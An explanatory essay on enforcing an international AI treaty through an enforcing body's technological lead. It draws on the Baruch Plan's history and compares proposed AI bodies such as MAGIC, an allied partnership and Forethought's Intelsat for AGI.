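# Enforcing an international AI agreement through the enforcing body's own lead in AI

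## What does it mean for an AI authority to enforce an agreement through its technological lead?

Several researchers have proposed that states limit the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty and set up a joint international body to build or hold the most capable systems. If its AI were better than anyone else's, this body could go beyond monitoring and use that advantage to make states comply with the treaty. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. No such authority exists for AI, so any example is hypothetical.

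Suppose thirty states sign a treaty under which only the joint body may train AI models above a certain size. One of the thirty builds a data centre, registers it as a weather-forecasting site and starts a training run several times over the limit. The body's inspectors notice that the site draws far more power than weather forecasting needs, and they work out that it is training a model. The government denies this, and the run will finish in about two months.

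The agreement here is the treaty, a pact by which states limit or share the development of advanced AI, and the authority is the joint body. The inspectors carried out verification, which means finding out whether a party is keeping to the terms. Enforcement begins only after they file their report, and it means making a party keep to the terms by reward, denial, penalty or force.

### Why catching a violator is not enough

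Arms controllers faced this problem long before AI. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on it while the superpowers were discussing a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. A year later he restated the point by asking what happens after detection.

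Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's own answers, most of which were gloomy. Sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. The injured country might not want to risk its larger plans over a past breach. World opinion against the violator would fade. The injured country could rebuild the arms it had given up under the treaty, but that would only return both sides to where they started, so the violator would lose nothing by trying ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Iklé concluded that to deter violations, the other parties had to show in advance that they would go further than restoring the old position, by spending more on arms and risking fiercer competition.

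The record since then supports much of this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security arrangements, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both can investigate a state and report it to the UN Security Council, but they can do little more on their own. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 and kept using them. The OPCW suspended Syria's membership rights in 2021, Russia used its vetoes in the Security Council, and the matter stayed largely unresolved.

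That was a failure of enforcement, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme was a failure of verification. The programme employed over 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991, in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors, and Western governments learned its scale from defectors. Iran's case falls between the two. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA confirmed the breach, and years of sanctions and talks produced a deal in 2015. In 2018 the United States, one of the enforcers, withdrew from the deal and reimposed sanctions, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

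Enforcement is also difficult because, as Roberts noticed in treaties with many members, a breach may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states in Iraq's. An authority with its own means of enforcement would not have to assemble a willing coalition each time, which is a large part of its appeal.

### What the violator stands to gain

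How much the secret training run matters depends on what the finished model can do, and how soon.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's summary of an expert assessment. A run produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The authority therefore cannot undo a finished run by closing the data centre if a copy of the weights is already stored elsewhere.

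Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, also requires that the AI do this work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AI systems might take over the work of improving AI. They call the very rapid progress that would result an intelligence explosion. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think such a feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

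Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's programme and the deal that restrained it. If Scher and colleagues are even roughly right, an AI authority would have a small fraction of that time to respond to a breakout, in which a violator rushes to a forbidden capability before others can stop it. Iklé's remedy of going back to the old position would also fail, because the other states could resume their own training but would start from behind. If AI progress turns out to be gradual, slower penalties may be enough, and the authority would have less need for a lead. Much of the case for this kind of enforcement therefore depends on whether progress will be gradual, which nobody has settled.

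### Four models of a third party

In his research agenda *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2018) listed a long breakout time and breaches that are quick and easy to verify among the conditions that favour cooperation between states. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on both counts. He then asked what a third party, an institution separate from the competing states, could do about this, and described four models.

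The mildest form of AI authority is an international safety agency, which sets and administers standards so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. Dafoe thought this was almost certainly worth pursuing, and feasible. In the weather-station case, such an agency would only have set the size limit.

A body modelled on the IAEA or the World Trade Organization would also check on states, rule that one of them had broken the terms, and authorise the rest to impose sanctions. The offending government's training run would continue while twenty-nine other governments each decided how much trade they were prepared to lose over it.

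In Dafoe's next model, the institution has enough capability to enforce cooperation itself. He did not specify what kind of capability. It might be soldiers, control of a market that every state needs, or AI.

In the strongest model, the institution itself controls the dangerous technology. The model is named after the Atomic Development Authority, which the American plans of 1946 would have put in charge of dangerous atomic activities. Dafoe wrote that an AI version would involve a global development regime that has a monopoly on a technology of military importance and is sufficiently outside the control of the great powers.

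An authority that enforces an agreement through its technological lead has the most advanced AI and uses that AI, or access to it, to hold states to the agreement. This is where the self-enforcing institution and the Atomic Development Authority overlap. A body can easily hold a powerful technology without using it for enforcement, as the IAEA does with its bank of nuclear fuel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions the fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority together as examples of organisations that hold powerful technologies. Its list of possible functions separates building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) from monitoring compliance, and gives no existing institution for either. The paper does speculate about combining the two, suggesting that a "technologically empowered neutral coalition" might calm a race between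 states, because falling behind would matter less, and that its AI might help monitor whether others were following the rules.

Dafoe used the word "monopoly," which is stronger than "lead." Under a monopoly, anyone else who has the technology is in breach of the agreement. If the authority has only a lead, other states keep their own AI, which may be quite good, and the authority must stay ahead of them to enforce the agreement.

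### Whose lead is it?

A technological lead is the margin by which one actor's AI capability exceeds that of the next most capable actor. Writers on AI strategy call a lead a decisive strategic advantage when it is large enough for its holder to dominate all other actors. A lead of a few months may fall well short of that. It is also easy to credit an international body with a lead that actually belongs to another actor.

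The authority's own lead consists of AI systems that it controls and can decide by itself to use. Forethought's note describes a project that might build such a lead. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and its members would ban frontier training everywhere else. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival catching up.

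An authority's own lead is different from the lead of its strongest member. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That lead belonged to American companies and, indirectly, to the American government. An authority that borrowed its models from them could act against the weather station only while Washington agreed, and could hardly act against Washington at all. Shared ownership does not entirely remove the problem. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres, and a simple majority would settle most questions. The plan tries to separate the authority's lead from the American one by requiring a two-thirds majority for major decisions, splitting model weights among the founding members, and giving each founding member's leaders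 switches that could shut the data centres down.

Control of inputs is a different kind of power, and a country can have it without having good AI. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, which is why Forethought would make them founding members. They could refuse to supply even the United States. States already use this power, and Ho and colleagues cite the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that keep certain chips and chip-making machines from China. But it works slowly, because it can deprive a violator of chips for its next training run but can't stop the run in the weather station, which uses chips that are already installed.

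How the authority can respond to a breach depends on which advantage it has. If it has its own lead in AI, it can respond directly. If a member holds the lead, the authority has to persuade that member first. If it only has influence over chip supplies, it may be unable to stop a prohibited training run before it finishes.

### Which terms, and against whom

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the rules that an authority would have to enforce. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since the largest runs of 2025 probably used a hundred times as much compute, and DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, used about four times as much. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16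 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because a compute limit constrains AI development less as those methods improve.

That draft doesn't give any authority a lead in AI. Its limits apply to everyone, a council led by the United States and China would be in charge, and its backers accept that the United States would give up its lead. An authority that enforces by staying ahead needs a rule that lets it do what the parties may not, such as Forethought's ban on frontier training outside the project. Such an agreement could also forbid certain uses of AI, such as military ones. These may be harder to police than training, because a forbidden use may need only a copy of the weights and far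 less hardware than a large training run, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

Enforcement is simplest against members, at least in principle, because they have consented to the rules and penalties. Non-members have not, yet Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover every country. They expect that a pact between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years. There is precedent for using trade to put pressure on non-members. Roberts notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention bars sales of certain industrially useful chemicals to states that stay out. Forethought's version would exclude a country from AI-related trade unless it stopped training frontier models, whether or not it joined the project. Disabling a non-member's data centre for breaking a rule it never accepted would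 be much closer to an act of war than cutting off trade.

Private groups complicate this further. An authority would normally deal with a company or a criminal network through the government of the country where it operates, but that government may be unwilling to act or may not know the group exists. Cost limits the number of such groups for now, but Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $10 million today would cost $100,000 in four years.

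## What did the Baruch Plan propose, and why did it fail?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it dropped them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. That November the American, British and Canadian governments proposed a United Nations commission to find a way of controlling the weapon. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. Its members were the countries on the Security Council plus Canada. At Soviet insistence, the Commission answered on security matters to the Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto.

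Secretary of State James Byrnes needed an American proposal, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited a board of consultants, mostly from business and engineering, under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and drafted most of the plan. The board finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

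### An authority that would own the mines

Lilienthal's board rejected the simplest scheme, which would have left atomic energy in national hands, banned bombs and relied on inspectors to catch cheats. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that uranium passes through much the same mines, refineries and reactors whether the owner wants electricity or bombs. Inspectors would have had to follow the material through every stage and judge what the operators meant to do with it, and the board did not trust any single checkpoint to be enough.

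The board also doubted that enough qualified inspectors could be found. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were watching, in a field that was changing quickly, and few good scientists would want to do police work. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would irritate every country that had to admit them, and the board expected Americans to dislike them as much as anyone. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

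The board traced these troubles to rivalry between states, so it proposed to take the dangerous work away from them. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refineries, and plants that made bomb material, as well as some reactors. The United States would hand over its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose, so nobody would have to judge intentions. The warning would also come early, because mining is the first step in the process. Under a similar rule, the inspectors in the weather-station example would not have had to work out what the data centre was computing, because owning that many chips would itself have been a violation.

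States could keep research reactors and power stations under licence. This depended on "denaturing", or mixing the fuel with another isotope that would spoil it as an explosive and be hard to remove. Other scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI in mind, conclude that the planners had gambled on a speculative technical fix that was never shown to work. The board also believed that uranium was rare enough for one organisation to manage, but prospectors later found it in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

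The Authority would also run large laboratories to study weapons as well as peaceful uses. Inspectors can't look for a method they have never heard of, so the board wanted the Authority's own scientists to discover any new way to make a bomb first. It also hoped the research would attract able people who wouldn't want to work for a police force.

### Insurance against collapse

If all the dangerous plants stood in one country, that country could seize them and immediately have a bomb programme. The board therefore wanted the Authority to spread its plants among several countries in what it called a "strategic balance". If the Authority or the UN then broke up, each of the main powers would have some plants on its own soil and know that the others did too. None would start the new arms race far behind, so joining the scheme would be less risky. A government thinking of seizing its local plants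 would also have to expect its rivals to seize theirs.

But this insurance puts the means of making bombs in more countries. Bernard Baruch gave a rough estimate of the danger when he presented the American plan to the UN (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret.

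The plan also required the Soviet government to accept a risk during the transition. Early on, every working plant would still be in the United States, and Wu notes that the board openly said the Americans would have the advantage if the scheme broke down then. The balance would protect the Soviet Union only after the Authority had built plants elsewhere.

The board proposed no penalties. It expected that a serious violation would probably lead to war, and it thought technical advisers should not plan one. Acheson and Lilienthal both accepted that the scheme would only warn the world, while there was still time to act, that a country had started towards a bomb.

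### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946 to represent the United States at the Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and senators trusted him to protect American secrets. He knew little about atomic energy. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe think vanity was one reason he wrote his own.

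Baruch's speech on 14 June 1946 kept much of the earlier report. The Authority would still own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Mining was the main exception. A mining engineer on his delegation doubted that the Authority could manage every deposit, and mining executives lobbied him against international ownership. Baruch replaced ownership of the mines with "dominion", a vaguer term that could allow private companies to mine under supervision.

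His largest addition was punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure". He listed five offences in the speech that Atomic Archive reproduces:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

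Baruch left the nations to settle the penalties, asking only that they be serious and as certain as possible. He was much firmer about procedure, and wanted the great powers to have no veto in atomic matters. He told the Commission, "The bomb does not wait upon debate." If a country could go from seizing a plant to having a bomb in under a year, the Security Council would have no time for a long argument.

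Baruch had to fight inside his own government for sanctions that no country could veto. According to Wu, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable in the politics of the day. Of the military chiefs Baruch consulted, Eisenhower and Nimitz had doubts and Spaatz was in favour. Truman sided with Baruch. The position was awkward for the United States because its negotiators had wanted the veto in the UN Charter a year earlier, when they were unwilling to let other countries order American troops into action.

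### A lead in knowledge and a monopoly of bombs

Baruch said that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge and development, a duty that bears directly on the enforcement of an AI agreement. This lead would give it, in addition to its legal authority, "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". To maintain the lead, he proposed that only the Authority be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

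In Atomic Archive's text of the plan, Baruch says the Authority needs its knowledge to understand atomic energy well enough to detect misuse, and to keep redrawing the line between dangerous and harmless work as the science changes. Both are verification tasks. Baruch also said that research on explosives would help prevent illicit bomb-making, but he never described the Authority using superior knowledge to stop a violator. It is hard to see how it could have, since understanding a secret reactor better than its owners did would not have let the Authority shut it down from a distance. The Authority would have had some leverage as the supplier of reactor fuel, which it could presumably have refused to a government that broke the rules, though Baruch did not list that among his penalties.

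Zaidi and Dafoe read Baruch's promise of swift punishment as including the possibility of atomic attack. In 1946 only the American air force could have carried out such an attack, so the international body would have had to rely on the decisive lead of one member, the United States, for military enforcement.

The plan would also have eventually removed that force, because the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the control system was working. The Authority would then have been the best-informed atomic organisation, but with no weapon to use against a state that ignored it. Lilienthal's board had left open whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or go to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that this was deliberate, because some of the plan's supporters wanted total destruction and others wanted a UN atomic force. Baruch did not settle the question either.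 His threat of punishment was therefore most believable during the transition, while the United States still had bombs, which was also when the Soviet Union had most to fear from it.

### Who would go first?

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament before international controls. States would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs, which only the United States then had, within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and on ways of ensuring compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally think the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept, and wanted propaganda and perhaps some clues about the American programme.

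Gromyko called international ownership of atomic industry "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Soviet negotiators later agreed to periodic inspection of declared plants, but they refused to let inspectors live in the country, and the other delegations thought the Soviets offered almost nothing for dealing with hidden plants. Inspection posed a real risk to the Soviet Union because the inspectors' list of sites could also serve as a list of targets. This conflict between openness and security is now a standard explanation of why arms control is rare.

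The worst quarrel was over the stages of the transition. The consultants didn't want to write about stages because they thought it was bad tactics to build distrust of the Soviets into the offer, but Acheson's committee insisted. According to Wu, Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of science, argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a huge army, so giving up the bomb in a single step would make the Soviets the stronger side. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith. If every country complied, the Authority would move to the next stage, and if not, the United States would still have its bombs.

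To the Soviets, this looked like a trap. The first step would be a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which would require them to reveal what they had. The Americans would give up their bombs last, on no stated date, and could keep making them in the meantime. A writer in *Pravda* questioned these terms, and Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made the same complaint. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, he said that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ores, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before he decided whether to continue.

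In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Both his fear and the Soviet one were reasonable, because Baruch's order of steps would have exposed the Soviet Union first and Gromyko's would have exposed the United States first. Soviet negotiators admitted that a ban might not lead to a second agreement on controls. By 1947 the delegates could not agree on what it meant to "destroy" a bomb, because any definition raised the question of when. Reordering the stages could not easily have solved this while only one side had the weapon.

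### Did the veto matter?

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which several well-informed Americans thought was a waste. The columnist Walter Lippmann argued in June 1946 that a serious breach by a great power would break up the UN anyway, so the right to veto punishment would mean nothing. Acheson agreed. Wallace added that once a country had broken the treaty, the others were free to do whatever they thought necessary, up to declaring war, without the Security Council's permission.

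Zaidi and Dafoe accept this argument and call the veto strategically irrelevant. They are surely right about the case everybody had in mind, a Soviet bomb programme. Only war or the threat of it could have stopped Stalin, and the United States would have decided on that for itself. The veto might matter more when the violator is a small state with a powerful ally. Russia's vetoes over Syria's chemical weapons left other states able to act, but denied them the Security Council's approval and made it easier to do nothing.

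Baruch's demand to remove the veto harmed the negotiations, whatever its strategic worth. Gromyko made the veto his first line of resistance. Baruch had repeatedly told the American public that the demand was essential, which left him little room to drop it.

At the end of December 1946, the Commission voted on a report that drew largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, while Wu places it in the Atomic Energy Commission. The count supports Wu's account, because twelve countries took part and the Council then had only eleven members. The Commission sent the report to the Council on 31 December, and the Council sent the matter back in March 1947. The abstentions worked as a veto, since a control plan without the Soviet Union was pointless. Baruch resigned after the vote.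 The talks continued through two more reports, and the Soviet Union cast an actual veto in the summer of 1948. The General Assembly voted 40 to 6 for the majority plan but could not bind anyone, and it suspended the talks in November 1949.

### What the American lead achieved

American officials had hoped the bomb would give them more leverage over the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, thought at first that the United States could trade atomic information for a freer Soviet political system, but he had dropped the idea by September 1945. Byrnes began as a hawk, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that he came to support international control in December 1945 after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. While the United States was the only country with the bomb, communist governments consolidated their power across Eastern Europe and Stalin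 blockaded Berlin. Wu concludes that the bomb was too destructive to be useful in such disputes.

It did even less to stop the Soviet atomic programme. The attack on Hiroshima made Stalin speed the programme up. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think that he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he expected either to catch up or to make up the difference with his army. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. In a short introduction to Soviet documents, University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement possible or desirable. These accounts are consistent with one another, but they should be treated with some caution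 because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In 1944 Bush and James Conant, another scientific adviser, had told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty, and Truman believed him. Groves was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 had secured 97% of world output. Because the effort was secret, few people could challenge his forecast, and the same secrecy rules kept better-informed scientists from arguing with him. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many policymakers even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests because they thought there would be nothing to detect for years. The Soviet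 Union tested a bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners.

American leaders also knew little about their own arsenal. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Groves guarded the figure so closely that the officers planning for war did not know it, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. Stalin had no better count, so the monopoly's reputation may have been more useful to the United States than the bombs would have been in a war.

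The United States had the world's largest economy and a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, but this lead did not produce an agreement and caused no obvious delay to the Soviet programme. A lead might still force a rival to accept terms in other circumstances. The United States never threatened to bomb the Soviet Union if Stalin refused to sign, so we don't know how he would have responded. Political scientists have since studied nuclear threats in many other crises.

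### The calls for an ultimatum

Some people wanted to make the threat openly. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military writer George Eliot argued that the United States should order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed by atomic bombs. This would have used the American technological lead to enforce an agreement against a state that had never joined it. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham had suggested that the United States try to overthrow the Soviet government by subversion and, if that failed, bomb its military targets. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay also favoured using force before the Soviets had the bomb. These examples come from Zaidi and Dafoe's account.

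Scholars have disagreed about whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war or to start one. Zaidi and Dafoe describe him as wanting to use the threat of war as part of a plan for world peace. A man who heard him speak remembered him saying that America should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviets could retaliate.

Several things kept the idea of a preventive strike from becoming policy. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles. The military obstacles were at least as serious. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered, and American planners didn't know where many targets were. They also expected a strike to start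 a general war, in which the Soviet army would overrun much of Europe and hold it for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe put the likely deaths in the millions on the Soviet side and the hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, though they admit these figures are crude and have no clear source.

Overconfidence also made a preventive war less likely. Officials who believed that the Soviets were a decade or two from a bomb saw no need for such a desperate measure in 1947, and many of them expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union in the meantime. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence about Soviet sites and more alarm about Soviet progress could have made a strike a realistic option. This is worrying because it suggests that better information would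 not necessarily make an enforcing authority more restrained.

In their judgement, the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved it. They can imagine success only in a very different 1946, for instance one in which Stalin had died and his successors had accepted a junior place in the world, or one in which the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and similar armies, so that each could give up as much as the other. Because Baruch and his advisers expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, they were less willing to compromise and preferred no deal to a weaker one.

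### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and they list differences between AI and nuclear technology, most of which make control harder. Governments paid for early atomic research and owned the results, whereas private companies do most AI development and would probably continue regardless of what governments did. AI already had many commercial uses by March 2021, when they wrote, while in 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy was worth. AI also has lower barriers to entry. They also thought that AI was more open and international than the bomb had been, though this is less true now that leading companies keep the weights of many of their best models private.

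Checking on a rival is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from a distance, and the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control without disrupting much other industry. The Authority's rule against private mining would have interfered with few companies, while an equally strict rule about computer chips would affect a large part of the economy.

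People in 1946 could also easily imagine the danger, because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. The risk of an AI accident is subtler and more theoretical, and governments may have to agree on controls before anything comparable has happened. AI accidents may be harder to prevent, too, because an intelligent system can adapt to its surroundings, unlike a bomb or a power station. And the diplomats of 1946 had just come through a world war, which made radical proposals seem more reasonable.

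The political comparison was more encouraging, at least in 2021. Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers of their day had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union, and knew more about each other. These political conditions could change faster than the technical differences.

For an authority that relies on staying ahead, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how much a lead is worth. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more or better bombs add little to its security, and a rival's advantage in numbers matters much less. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would similarly stop being useful. If they are right, an AI authority's lead could continue to give it power over states that already had strong AI systems, but it would also give those states a lasting reason to try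 to catch up.

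## Which proposed AI bodies could lead the world, and for how long?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear arms control predate OpenAI and Anthropic. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed a dispute over whether governments could slow the arrival of software as capable as skilled humans. Several writers had called for regulation to allow more time to make such machines safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some of them cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

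Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) considered how an AI treaty could be enforced. They expected it to need extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers, and they feared that a violator who secretly set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. But they thought that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules and take the next steps slowly.

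In that version, the enforcers are whichever powers are ahead. Later writers designed joint bodies that could replace them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares a broader range of ways to govern AI, including one it calls International Monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the plan that Forethought published in January 2026. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that launched communications satellites in the 1960s.

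| Proposal | Who belongs | Who holds the best AI | What others may not do | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs | One secure facility | Train above a compute threshold | Cloud companies block large runs; members restrict chip exports |
| International Monopoly (Emery‑Xu and colleagues) | Ideally all nations | A single international body | Build the most powerful AI without the body | Control of chips, secrecy, the size of the headstart |
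| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, democratic allies, companies | The partnership, under American leadership | No outright ban | The newest chips go to the partnership first |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founding countries; others can buy in | The project, through companies it hires | Train above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Offenders lose AI-related trade |

### Who joins, and who is left to outrun

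How large a lead the authority needs depends on which countries join. If every country with strong AI has joined and given up its own large training runs, the authority only has to stay ahead of smaller states and secret projects. If China stays out, it has to stay ahead of China as well.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the widest possible membership. The United States and China might sponsor the consortium with a first group of supporters, and every other country would have a credible promise that it could join. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that openness conflicts with security, so they would let many countries take part in the ban on outside training but allow only a small number of carefully vetted researchers to see the consortium's work.

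Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high. He instead proposes an AI partnership between the United States, European allies, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies such as Britain, Australia and Norway, whose access depended partly on how much they paid. The American government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others, so much of the partnership's lead would belong to the United States. Belfield ranks the partnership above both a purely private project and a purely national one on five criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility.

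The founders of Intelsat for AGI would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the four chip-supply countries that Forethought wants to include. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it, but he would encourage China to join later. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join.

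Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group could put the project's lead at risk, because the Taiwanese company TSMC is the most important manufacturer of advanced AI chips. Belfield noted in 2024 that TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. The founders would therefore control much of the equipment for making chips but not the most important factories. Taiwan could join later, and Forethought hopes to get supply commitments from countries outside the founding group, but a project that depends on its lead would still be relying on an outside supplier. MacAskill accepts that a narrow project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could cause a race or a conflict. He prefers the narrow version because he thinks it is more achievable and less prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

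The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an advocacy group, takes the 1946 plan as its model. Anyone who does so faces the same dispute as before over whether the leading country or its rivals should give something up first.

### Who would actually have the best AI?

MAGIC would have a legal monopoly before it had a technical lead. Its scientists would start with models about as capable as those already in use, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within limits. They would move on to a slightly more capable model only after proving the previous one safe. If they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC's AI might at first be no better than what several companies already had, and it could stay at that level for years, so MAGIC's advantage would come entirely from stopping others from advancing.

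Belfield's partnership would build its lead in stages. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would pay in advance for the next one and train a pilot model on it. If that went well, it would repeat this every year or two with newer chips and a larger budget. It could then sell its used chips to licensed organisations in member countries, which would be about one generation behind.

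Belfield estimated in September 2024 that, if earlier trends continued, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of the largest nuclear power stations. Few companies could afford that, and he thought governments might have to share the cost.

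Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they produced. Its lead would come mainly from training runs three or ten times the usual size. MacAskill accepts that paying for these runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would make that trade because he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

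He also thinks the project would have to begin soon. On current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments might find it politically difficult to spend even that much, let alone $10 trillion for a run ten times larger. The treaty would be temporary. Forethought's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

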